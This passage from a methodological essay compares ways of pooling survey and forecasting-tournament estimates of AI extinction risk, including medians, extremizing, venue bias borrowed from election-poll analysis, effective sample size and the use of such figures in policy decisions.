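Respondents can move an average by exaggerating. If the safety leaders had answered 99% instead of 25%, the mean of the working set would rise from 7.1% to 21.9% and the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 9.5%. The median would stay at 3%, as it would if the superforecasters had said one in a trillion. The median is therefore a good choice when some respondents may be exaggerating to influence the result, or when many of the answers are careless.

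With only five figures, however, the median is one group's answer, in this case that of just 29 XPT experts. It is also unaffected by how far away the other answers are. Someone who learned that the safety leaders had good reasons for 25% would want the pooled figure to reflect that, but the median would stay the same.

Answers far from the middle are sometimes the best informed. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2016) starts from research showing that attention to contrarian minorities can make pooled forecasts more accurate. A trimmed mean removes those minorities. Trimming is most useful for individual answers within a survey, where cutting the top and bottom 5% mainly removes typing errors and jokes. When there are only five groups to combine, dropping the highest and lowest discards 40% of the sources.

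### Why extremizing can work

Neyman and Roughgarden explain extremizing with a coin that has an unknown bias. Every frequency of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the starting estimate for heads is 50%. One person tosses the coin once, sees heads, and should raise her estimate to 67%. Another person tosses it separately, gets the same result and also reports 67%. The average of the two reports is 67%, but someone who hears both can infer that two separate tosses came up heads, which justifies an estimate of 75%.

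If both people had watched the same toss, 67% would be right, and moving to 75% would count that toss twice. The right extremizing factor therefore depends on how much evidence the sources share. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's models, the best factor for five experts is 5 if their evidence is entirely separate, and 1 (no extremizing) if they all have the same evidence.

An analyst who doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps has to choose a compromise extremizing factor. Neyman and Roughgarden derive the one that does best in the worst case, assuming roughly that each additional expert adds less information than the one before. It is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it never exceeds 1.73. With five experts, a plain average is guaranteed to achieve 34% of the improvement over the starting estimate that someone with all the evidence could achieve, and extremizing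 raises the guarantee to 41%. These results are for averages of ordinary numbers, so applying the factor to log-odds is an extrapolation, although doing so worked well on the Metaculus questions.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives random error as another reason for extremizing. An estimate near 0% can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose two people both believe 1%, but one reports 2 units of log-odds too high and the other 2 units too low. They will report 6.9% and 0.14%, and the mean is 3.5%. Extremizing the mean corrects some of this error. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 1%, so anyone who has done that has no such error to correct.

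### Why it is unsafe for AI risk

The sources on AI risk share much of their evidence. The gap between the XPT's two groups persisted through the tournament's debates, so facts that only one side had can't explain most of it. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from people's general outlook rather than from separate evidence about AI.

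*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl et al., 2017) found that even in its theoretical models, the best rules sometimes don't extremize, and when they do, they can run counter to existing methods.

Another problem is knowing whether to move the combined estimate up or down. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, which combines to 9 to 1 against, so the right answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the right answer is 50%. Both experts report 25% in either case, so an analyst can't know which way to move without knowing the prior, meaning the probability people held before they saw the evidence.

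With a prior that has log-odds L0, the formula for extremizing becomes

pooled L = L0 + d × (average of the log-odds − L0)

When the prior is 50%, L0 is 0, which gives the simpler formula. For the working set, a factor of 1.5 gives very different results depending on the prior.

| Prior | Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
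| 0.1% | 16% |

Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 without specifying a prior amounts to choosing the first row. It assumes that, before looking at any evidence, everyone put the chance of AI killing us all at 50%, so an answer of 5% reflects strong evidence of safety. For someone who started at 0.1%, perhaps because humanity has survived for so long, the same 5% would reflect strong evidence of danger.

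Using probabilities instead of log-odds doesn't avoid the problem. With a prior of 50% and the five-expert factor of 1.53, the mean of 7.1% becomes minus 16%.

On Metaculus, the share of past questions that resolved "yes" can serve as a rough prior, which is where the 36% in the earlier table came from. There is no such record for extinction, and much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' project is about the prior itself, so choosing one would settle the question in advance. The safest factor for AI extinction is therefore 1.

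### Counting people or counting venues

All the results so far give each row of the working set the same weight. An analyst could instead give each respondent the same weight. The five groups have 1,573 respondents, and 1,321 of them (84%) took part in ESPAI. If every respondent had given their group's median, the mean would be 5.3%, the geometric mean of odds 4.4% and the median 5%. These are close to ESPAI's own 5% because the other four groups have little effect on the result.

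Averaging individual answers instead of the five medians could give a much higher figure. ESPAI's mean was 16.2% and the safety leaders' was 34%. Even if every other respondent had said zero, the mean for all 1,573 people would be 14.9%, about twice the 7.1% from averaging the medians. An analyst who switches from averaging venues to averaging people may therefore also switch from medians to means without noticing.

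Weighting each group equally has the opposite flaw, because each of the 29 XPT experts counts as much as 46 ESPAI respondents. The result also depends on how organisers divide up their samples. Combining the two XPT groups into one figure of 1.1%, so that the tournament counts once, raises the geometric mean of odds for the set from 3.2% to 4.3%, even though no one's opinion has changed.

A standard way to choose between these extremes is to give each source a weight proportional to

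1 / (b² + s² / m)

where b is the typical size of a venue's bias in log-odds, s is the spread of individual answers within a group and m is the number of respondents. If there were no venue bias, b would be 0 and the weights would be proportional to the number of people. The larger the bias, the less a big sample helps, because all of its members share that bias.

Suppose b is 1 and s is 4, roughly the spread of the XPT's individual forecasts for AI extinction. ESPAI then gets about 1.5 times the weight of the XPT experts, although it has 46 times as many respondents. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, the same as with equal weights. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for venues that differ this much, provided each venue counts only once. If an organiser has published estimates for several groups, the analyst should combine them first or split one venue's weight among them.

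### Settling the rule in advance

An analyst who tries every rule in the first table, with and without the highest and lowest figures, can choose a result between 0.3% and 8.8%. Each choice is defensible, so readers can't tell whether the analyst chose a rule on its merits or for the result it gives.

The remedy is to write down the method before calculating anything. The note should state the target question, which sources are included and why, whether the unit is the person or the venue, the weights, the rule, and how answers of exactly zero will be handled. If the rule extremizes, the note should also give the factor and the prior. An analyst who already knows the estimates can't choose the rule entirely blind, but can ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to choose it from a description of the sources and the purpose.

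The choice between the two main rules, the linear pool and the average of the log-odds, should depend on the purpose. The linear pool is better for decisions that depend on expected losses, such as how much to spend on prevention. It has done slightly worse on resolved questions, but the disagreement about AI extinction looks more like uncertainty over which group is right than like separate pieces of evidence to be added together. The average of the log-odds is better for summarizing expert opinion, or as a starting point that others will update, because a single high figure can't dominate it so easily. The median is better for individual survey answers and for sources that may be exaggerating on purpose.

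The report should give the results of both main candidate rules, whichever it presents first, and show how each result changes when the source with the highest or lowest estimate is left out. It should also list the original estimates beside the pooled figure, so that readers can apply another rule if they prefer.

For AI extinction by 2100, the restated estimates were 0.4–5% for ESPAI and 0.38%, 2% and 3% for three other groups, leaving out the safety leaders. Weighting these four groups equally gives 1.4–2.6% with the linear pool and 1.0–1.9% with the average of the log-odds. Adding the safety leaders' 25% as an upper limit raises the maximum to 7.1% with the linear pool and 3.2% with the average of the log-odds. These figures count the XPT twice, because its two groups are included separately. Combining those two groups first, by the same rule, and leaving out the safety leaders gives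 1.4–2.9% with the linear pool and 1.0–2.2% with the average of the log-odds.

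## Estimating venue bias and counting overlap

None of the pooling rules removes the bias that a venue adds to its numbers. People who combine election polls have the same problem, but they can use election results to measure each pollster's bias, and there is nothing comparable for an AI catastrophe.

### How polling analysts measure bias

A pollster's "house effect" is the amount by which its polls lean towards one side because of how it finds respondents, words its questions or weights the answers. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) estimated house effects for five organisations that published 66 polls before Australia's federal election in October 2004. After dividing minor parties' votes between the two main sides, the polls' figures for the governing Coalition ranged from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the results of the previous 22 elections.

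Jackman's model treats each poll result as the true level of support on that day, plus the pollster's consistent lean (its "house effect"), plus sampling error. Support can change from day to day, but on election day it must equal the 52.74% that the Coalition won. If a pollster's results are consistently below the estimated support, the model can measure that lean. An internet poll of self-selected respondents underestimated the Coalition by an average of 5.7 points and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9, while the best telephone poll was off by 0.1 points.

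Jackman writes that without the election result, "the model unravels". In a version of the paper written before the vote, he instead assumed that the pollsters were right on average. They underestimated the Coalition by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3), so the assumption would have put the Coalition at about 50% on the day it won 52.7%.

Averaging more polls doesn't remove a bias they share. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied. Polls of the same race shared a bias of about 2 points on average, perhaps because pollsters miss the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote.

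The errors favoured neither party across all the elections, so the shared biases largely cancel over hundreds of races, but not within a single race. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is like a single race because it will resolve only once.

### Why the venues' average bias is unknowable

The polling model carries over to AI risk in log-odds. For venue j,

L_j = μ + v_j + e_j

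where L_j is the published estimate, μ is the common value that all the venues are trying to estimate, v_j is the venue effect and e_j is noise. If μ is the best-supported estimate, v_j includes a group's honest mistakes as well as its venue bias.

Now add any constant c to every venue effect and subtract it from the common value:

(μ − c) + (v_j + c) + e_j = μ + v_j + e_j = L_j

The two c's cancel, so the published estimates are the same whatever c is. We therefore can't use them to determine whether the risk is high and the venues understate it, or the risk is low and the venues exaggerate it. For example, the working set fits each column of this table equally well.

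| | Venues right on average | Venues too high on average | Venues too low on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | 3.2% | 0.45% | 20% |
| Effect for XPT superforecasters | −2.17 | −0.17 | −4.17 |
| Effect for Metaculus users | −0.50 | +1.50 | −2.50 |
| Effect for XPT AI experts | −0.08 | +1.92 | −2.08 |
| Effect for AI researchers (ESPAI) | +0.45 | +2.45 | −1.55 |
| Effect for AI safety leaders | +2.30 | +4.30 | +0.30 |

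In the second column, the superforecasters are nearly right and everyone else's estimates are too high, while in the third, the safety leaders are nearly right and everyone else's are too low. Analysts often make such a model solvable by forcing the venue effects to sum to zero, which amounts to choosing the first column. That assumption failed in Jackman's data. Adding more venues wouldn't test it, because the same c would cancel in each.

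Waiting for the outcome would hardly help either. Unlike an election result, which is a precise percentage, extinction either happens or doesn't. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour a risk estimate of 0.45% over one of 20% by only about 1.2 to 1, because both made survival likely (99.55% and 80%).

The figures in the working set were also up to three and a half years apart, so some of what looks like a venue effect may be a reaction to AI progress. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, give a similar warning about polls, where standard estimates of error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election because voters may change their minds.

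### What comparisons can show

Differences between venue effects are easier to estimate. If two groups answer the same question at the same time, subtracting one result from the other removes the common value, and c along with it:

L_A − L_B = v_A − v_B + noise

LEAP allows this comparison because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. ESPAI did the opposite, keeping the group fixed and randomly varying the question among three wordings. Neither design applies to the gap between ESPAI and the safety leaders, because the people, the wording and the date all differ.

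A crossed design combines the two approaches by giving every version of the question to every group. The XPT asked several groups many questions, and two of the groups and two of the AI questions are enough to illustrate the design.

| Log-odds of the median for 2100 | AI extinction | AI catastrophe | Effect of changing the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | −5.57 | −3.83 | 1.74 |
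| XPT AI experts | −3.48 | −1.99 | 1.48 |
| Effect of changing the group | 2.09 | 1.84 | |

The experts' log-odds are higher than the superforecasters' by a similar amount for both events, so we can roughly predict a missing figure from the other three. If the experts hadn't been asked about catastrophe, we could have added the 2.09 gap on extinction to the superforecasters' −3.83 on catastrophe. That gives a probability of 15%, compared with the experts' actual 12%.

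A crossed study can also show where most of the disagreement comes from. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, provide a good model. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the US economy, both overall and under different speeds of AI progress. They then split the variance of the forecasts using the law of total variance:

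total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

They further divided each part into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For experts' forecasts of GDP growth in 2050, disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario made up 26% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario was likely made up only 0.3%. The rest was uncertainty within individual forecasts. The experts' forecasts therefore differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all because they expected it at different times.

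The same arithmetic works on the four XPT medians in the table. About 60% of their variance lies between the groups and 40% between the events, with less than 1% left over. LEAP's organisers could also ask each panellist for a probability of rapid progress alongside the conditional forecasts of catastrophe. They would then know whether the panel disagrees more about the speed of AI progress or about its danger. But a decomposition can't reveal a bias common to all the estimates, because it only divides up the differences between them. Adding 2 to all four XPT log-odds, for example, would leave every share unchanged.

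A venue effect measured on one question may not apply to another. LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the economic survey in February 2026. The median economist put the probability of rapid AI progress at 20% in LEAP and 10% in the original study, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. But the two groups gave similar forecasts of growth in 2030 if progress is rapid, 3.0% and 3.3%. Adjusting these growth forecasts for the venue effect measured on the first question would have introduced a bias.

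Changes over time are also easier to trust than levels. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels when an analyst tracks a trend. If LEAP asks the same panel of experts the same question next year and their odds of a catastrophe double, that is evidence that their opinion has changed, even if both figures are badly biased.

### An interval for the working set

Analysts who want an error range around the pooled figure have to assume something about the average bias. The simplest assumption is that the five venues are random draws from a large population of possible venues whose biases average zero. The working set has a mean log-odds of −3.40, or 3.2%, and a standard deviation of 1.62. The 95% interval is

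mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

With n = 5, the standard error is 1.62 / √5 = 0.72. The multiplier t is 2.78, larger than the 1.96 used for large samples, because five figures are too few to estimate precisely how much venues vary. The 95% interval is −5.40 to −1.39 in log-odds, or about 0.45% to 20%.

Using 1.96 assumes that the spread between venues is known. A shared bias can then be treated as an extra error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the standard error becomes √(0.72² + 1²) = 1.23.

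| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Spread between venues estimated from five figures | 0.45% to 20% |
| Spread between venues known | 0.8% to 12% |
| Spread known, plus a shared bias with standard deviation 1 | 0.3% to 27% |

The standard deviation of 1 in log-odds is a guess. It implies about a one in three chance that the venues together are wrong by a factor of more than 2.7 in the odds. Polling data can't provide a better value, because a 2-point error in a close election is only about 0.08 in log-odds. The error in AI risk estimates seems likely to be much larger, since ESPAI's change of wording alone moved the median by 0.75 in log-odds.

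The mismatched questions in the working set also affect these intervals. Only three of the five figures are direct estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Applying the first method to those three gives a central estimate of 1.3% and an interval from 0.09% to 17%, even though two of them come from the same tournament.

Recruiting more respondents would barely narrow the range. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 4 within each group, roughly as in the XPT, sampling noise explains about 9% of the variance among the five figures. With unlimited respondents in every group, the first interval would shrink from 0.45–20% to 0.5–18%.

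Adding more venues would narrow the range, but any bias they share would limit how far. Twenty venues with the same mean and spread would give a range of 1.5% to 6.7% if they had no shared bias. With a shared bias of standard deviation 1, even an infinite number of venues would leave a range of 0.5% to 19%.

### How many independent estimates are there?

Another way to describe shared error is to ask how many independent estimates would be as informative as the ones we have. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then

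effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five venues correlated at 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent venues. The 2,778 ESPAI respondents, correlated at 0.05, count as about 20 independent respondents. Ten times as many would still count as about 20, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation.

The formula follows from splitting each estimate's error into a separate part with variance u and a part shared by all the estimates with variance w. The correlation r between two estimates' errors is then w / (w + u). One estimate has an error variance of w + u, and the average of n estimates has w + u / n, because averaging reduces only the separate errors. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the effective number.

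The earlier guesses imply a correlation of about 0.05 between respondents. A venue bias with a standard deviation of 1 and individual answers with a standard deviation of 4 give r = 1 / (1 + 16), or 0.06. Even at r = 0.06, ESPAI's 1,321 answers to the main extinction question count as only 17 independent ones, and the 29 XPT experts count as 11.

The correlation between venues is harder to estimate, because the spread of their figures reflects only the errors they don't share. If r is 0.5, the shared error has the same standard deviation as the separate error, 1.62. Allowing for the shared error widens the interval with known spread to 0.1–52%. Replacing 5 with 1.7 in the standard error formula would give too narrow a range, since 1.62 leaves out the shared error. The value of 0.5 is a judgment, but not an unreasonable one, since Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50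 between polling biases in different races in the same state.

Shared respondents are the easiest kind of overlap to count. If k people answered two surveys with m1 and m2 respondents, the correlation between the surveys' noise is roughly k / √(m1 × m2). If five of the XPT's 29 AI experts were also among the 59 safety leaders, the correlation would be about 5 / √(29 × 59), or 0.12. This correlation matters little because noise is a small part of the total error. But organisers should ask respondents which other surveys they have answered, since a large overlap suggests that two venues recruit from the same community.

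Shared reading is probably more important, and it is much harder to measure. Suppose one forecaster publishes an estimate of 5%. A second would have said 1% on her own, but reads the first estimate and moves halfway towards it in log-odds, to 2.3%. Averaging the two published figures in log-odds gives 3.4%, while averaging their original views would have given 2.3%. The first forecaster's view therefore gets three quarters of the weight. To avoid this, organisers can record each forecaster's private answer before showing them earlier estimates, and ask which estimates they already know.

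The problem also affects reviews that count how many methods agree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They call these methods independent and say that the consistency strengthens the signal, though they add that all three share significant limitations. The agreement is some evidence, but survey respondents and market traders can read the models' forecasts, and everyone has seen the same AI releases, so the three methods might provide less evidence than two independent ones would.

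An analyst can also count one estimate several times if several sources cite it, so they should trace every figure back to the people who gave it before choosing n.

### Asking experts how biased each source is

Medical researchers often have to combine flawed studies without knowing how far each flaw distorted the results. One approach is to put a prior on the bias, meaning a range of plausible sizes chosen before looking at the result. If an assessor expects a source to be too high by m, with a variance of d, then

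adjusted estimate = L − m

adjusted variance = noise variance + d

Sources with a more uncertain bias get less weight in the average.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, tried this on eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomised trial. Four assessors compared each study with an ideal version of itself and with the question they wanted to answer, then marked a range for the effect of each flaw.

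Before the adjustment, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing antibodies to 0.28 of what they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.46. After the adjustment, the figure was 0.25, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The variance had almost tripled, but the injection still clearly worked. The four assessors' separate results were similar, from 0.25 to 0.31, but the assessors also wrote the paper together, so they weren't an independent check on one another.

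Like averaging correlated venues, this method can provide only a limited amount of information. In *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009) derived a limit on how much information studies at high risk of bias can provide. Turner and colleagues also admit that biases are probably correlated across studies. They didn't allow for this, so even their wider interval may be too narrow.

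It isn't clear how well experts judge bias. In *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues showed assessors pairs of trials and asked which was more biased. In 68% of cases the assessors called the two equally biased. When they chose one, they agreed with a statistical model of past trials 79% of the time on two kinds of flaw, but only 59% and 56% of the time on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. Medical researchers can at least test assessors' opinions against past trials, but no collection of past AI catastrophe forecasts exists for a similar test.

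### How a prior can decide the answer

With AI risk, a prior on the shared bias shifts the pooled estimate by the full amount of the assumed bias. Suppose one analyst believes that people who agree to answer questions about AI risk are unusually worried, and that every venue is therefore too high by 1 unit of log-odds. Her pooled estimate falls from 3.2% to 1.2%. Another believes that most people can't take an unprecedented disaster seriously, and that every venue is therefore too low by 1 unit. His estimate rises from 3.2% to 8.3%. Both analysts used the same five figures, which contain no evidence about the shared bias.

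Priors that assume zero bias on average at every venue can have a similar effect. Suppose an analyst gives the safety leaders' bias a standard deviation of 3 and everyone else's a standard deviation of 1. The safety leaders then get a ninth of the weight of each other group, and the pooled estimate is 2.0%. If the superforecasters get the standard deviation of 3 instead, the pooled estimate is 5.1%, although neither prior adjusts any group's estimate up or down.

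The reasoning can also become circular. Someone might decide that a number as high as the safety leaders' 25% must come from a biased group, and subtract 2 units to get 4.3%. The adjusted figure would then seem to confirm that the risk is low. Turner and colleagues warn assessors not to judge the size of this kind of bias from a study's result. They suggest hiding the results from assessors where possible, but anyone qualified to assess AI surveys probably knows the main figures already.

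A simple sensitivity analysis shows the pooled estimate for several sizes of shared bias. It doesn't require a prior, because it doesn't assign probabilities to those sizes.

| Shared bias, in log-odds | What it would mean | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | venues overstate the odds 7.4 times | 0.45% |
| +1 | venues overstate the odds 2.7 times | 1.2% |
| 0 | venues are right on average | 3.2% |
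| −1 | venues understate the odds 2.7 times | 8.3% |
| −2 | venues understate the odds 7.4 times | 20% |

Analysts can also calculate how large an error in the venues' estimates would move the pooled estimate past a given threshold. The pooled estimate drops below 1% if the venues overstate the odds by a factor of more than 3.3, and rises above 10% if they understate the odds by more than the same factor. Readers can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

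Choosing the range still takes judgment, since a table that stopped at ±1 would make the estimate look more secure. But readers can see the range and extend the table themselves, which is much harder to do with a prior hidden inside a model.

It makes sense to use priors for differences that somebody has measured, such as the effect of a question's wording on a particular group, and a sensitivity table for the shared bias. If a client wants a single interval, or a model requires one as input, the analyst can give the shared bias a mean of zero, state its standard deviation, and also report the interval calculated without the shared bias. An analyst who uses a mean other than zero should give a reason that doesn't depend on the estimates themselves.

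## What a pooled number can support

A range of 0.45% to 20% is too wide for most purposes, but some decisions would be the same at either end. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't act on such figures, however carefully they are combined.

### The case for keeping the estimates out of policy

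Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes the people it regulates an explanation of where its probability comes from. Restricting open releases of AI models, for example, would burden companies and users who may not believe in the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible explanations and reject them all.

One basis for a probability estimate is past experience. Insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for human extinction from AI, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

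Theory can also support a risk estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, which no tested model covers.

A forecaster's track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. With a logarithmic score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first reliably scored better.

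The figure of a hundred million questions depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. About five of the events would happen, and the forecaster who never goes below 1% would have predicted ten. An organiser could run that test, but a good record on lightning deaths and rare diseases wouldn't show that someone can judge the risk of extinction from AI, so the objection about reference classes still stands.

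They think pooling doesn't make the estimates reliable, because most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also point out that a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster should err on the high side. That last reason doesn't apply to extinction, because no forecaster would survive to be penalized.

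Two critics returned to the subject after Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" post in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into "a single baseless number". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, argues that even an accurate number might not help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose forecast of world demand for computing power may have been perfectly accurate, but whose planners hadn't asked whether that power would end up in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that the risk of AI extinction was exactly 3% still wouldn't know how it would happen or what could prevent it.

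### The case for stating the guesses

Katja Grace replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey, arguing that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future even when nobody states the probabilities. For example, a government that rushes a technology and one that regulates it are both guessing how large the harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. She doesn't think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says they should usually prompt more analysis instead of action on the exact figures.

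Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". She points out that "negligible" is also a claim about probability, just a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. A commenter on their essay argued that if the forecasts are too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

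Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but who also sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. If the person had said "very unlikely" each time, nobody could have spotted the problem.

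In their 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues examine forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which share many of the weaknesses of catastrophe risk estimates. Nobody has a track record on the question, and there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI expertise relative to forecasting skill. They recommend using forecasts to pick scenarios worth preparing for, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one.

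Both sides are partly right, because some uses of a number require only an honest answer, while others require an accurate one.

### Showing that some researchers are worried

The roughly 1,560 ESPAI respondents who are worried about extinction are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is, so pooling adds nothing here. Their answers have to be sincere for this purpose, but they don't have to be accurate. They don't show that most researchers are worried, or that the worried ones have good reasons. But they do remove one argument for ignoring the subject, that the people who know the technology see no danger in it.

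### Tracking change

A venue that always overstates the odds by the same factor can still show whether opinion is moving. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of these people, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

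Comparing the same people matters because a change in a panel's membership can look like a change of opinion. Suppose half of a 100-person panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 10%, for a mean of 6%. If 20 of the less worried members quit, the mean rises to 7% although nobody has changed their mind.

Comparisons across venues are much less reliable. A journalist could put ESPAI's 5% from 2023 beside the safety leaders' 25% from 2026 and report that experts' fears had quintupled in under three years. But the figures come from different groups, so both could be correct even if neither group's opinion had changed.

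Automated forecasts have a version of the membership problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a weekly dashboard of model forecasts. To keep using leading models, the institute will have to replace old ones, and different models can give quite different answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the ESPAI question and found that the typical answer rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. The institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks to show readers how much of any jump comes from the replacement.

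Hickman gives an example of tracking that worked. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. In the same weeks, newspapers were publishing predictions that contradicted each other. The invasion soon showed that the forecasters had moved in the right direction, but there will be no such check on a rising estimate of AI extinction risk.

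### Comparing scenarios and ranking risks

LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress (10% versus 2%). This ratio deserves more trust than either percentage, because it would still be about right if the panel exaggerated both risks by the same factor.

The experts weren't asked how much slowing AI down would cut the risk, so their answers don't show that it would cut it by a factor of five. Progress might be slow because the technology hit a limit, because of a war, or because governments agreed to restrain it, and these would have different effects on the risk. To learn what a treaty would do, an organiser has to ask forecasters for the risk with and without the treaty. Sarma and colleagues make the same recommendation, and say that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare 20%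 whether anything they do would change the risk.

The same survey can help rank AI against other dangers. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 to AI, more than to all other causes combined. If progress is slow, the share was roughly 30%. AI could still be the largest single risk in that case, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't split the rest among nuclear war, pandemics and other causes.

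A bias that affects all causes equally would leave this ranking unchanged, but people who work on AI might overrate AI in particular. A share of 67% means that AI's risk is about twice that of all other causes together, so AI no longer outweighs them if the panel overstates AI's risk by more than a factor of two relative to the rest. That isn't a large margin, since a change of wording alone doubled the odds in ESPAI. The ranking is a reasonable basis for deciding which risks to study, but a weak one for moving most of a budget from pandemics to AI.

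### Choosing a policy

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of losing L. If the probability of the loss without the measure is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × f × L. It is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost, so

p > C / (f × L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and an analyst only needs to know whether p is above or below it. If the threshold is 0.1%, every value from 0.45% to 20% is above it, so the measure is worthwhile. If the threshold is 5%, the range includes values on both sides, and the answer depends on the pooling rule, because the working set's arithmetic mean is 7.1% and its geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

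For example, a programme might cost $10 billion. If each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss L is $82 quadrillion.

| Share of the risk removed | Threshold for p | Worthwhile if p is between 0.45% and 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | yes |
| 1 in 400,000 | 5% | depends on p |
| 1 in 10 million | above 100% | no |

The verdict depends at least as much on f as on p. The range for p covers a factor of 44, but anyone's guess at f, how much a research programme reduces the risk of extinction, could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Surveys, tournaments and markets that ask only for p provide no information about f. For some measures f could even be negative, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it is for restrictions on AI development, and then no value of p would justify the measure.

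People can also confuse a fraction of the risk with percentage points. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of a 3.2% risk, the figure is about 260,000, which would still be an excellent result but is 31 times smaller.

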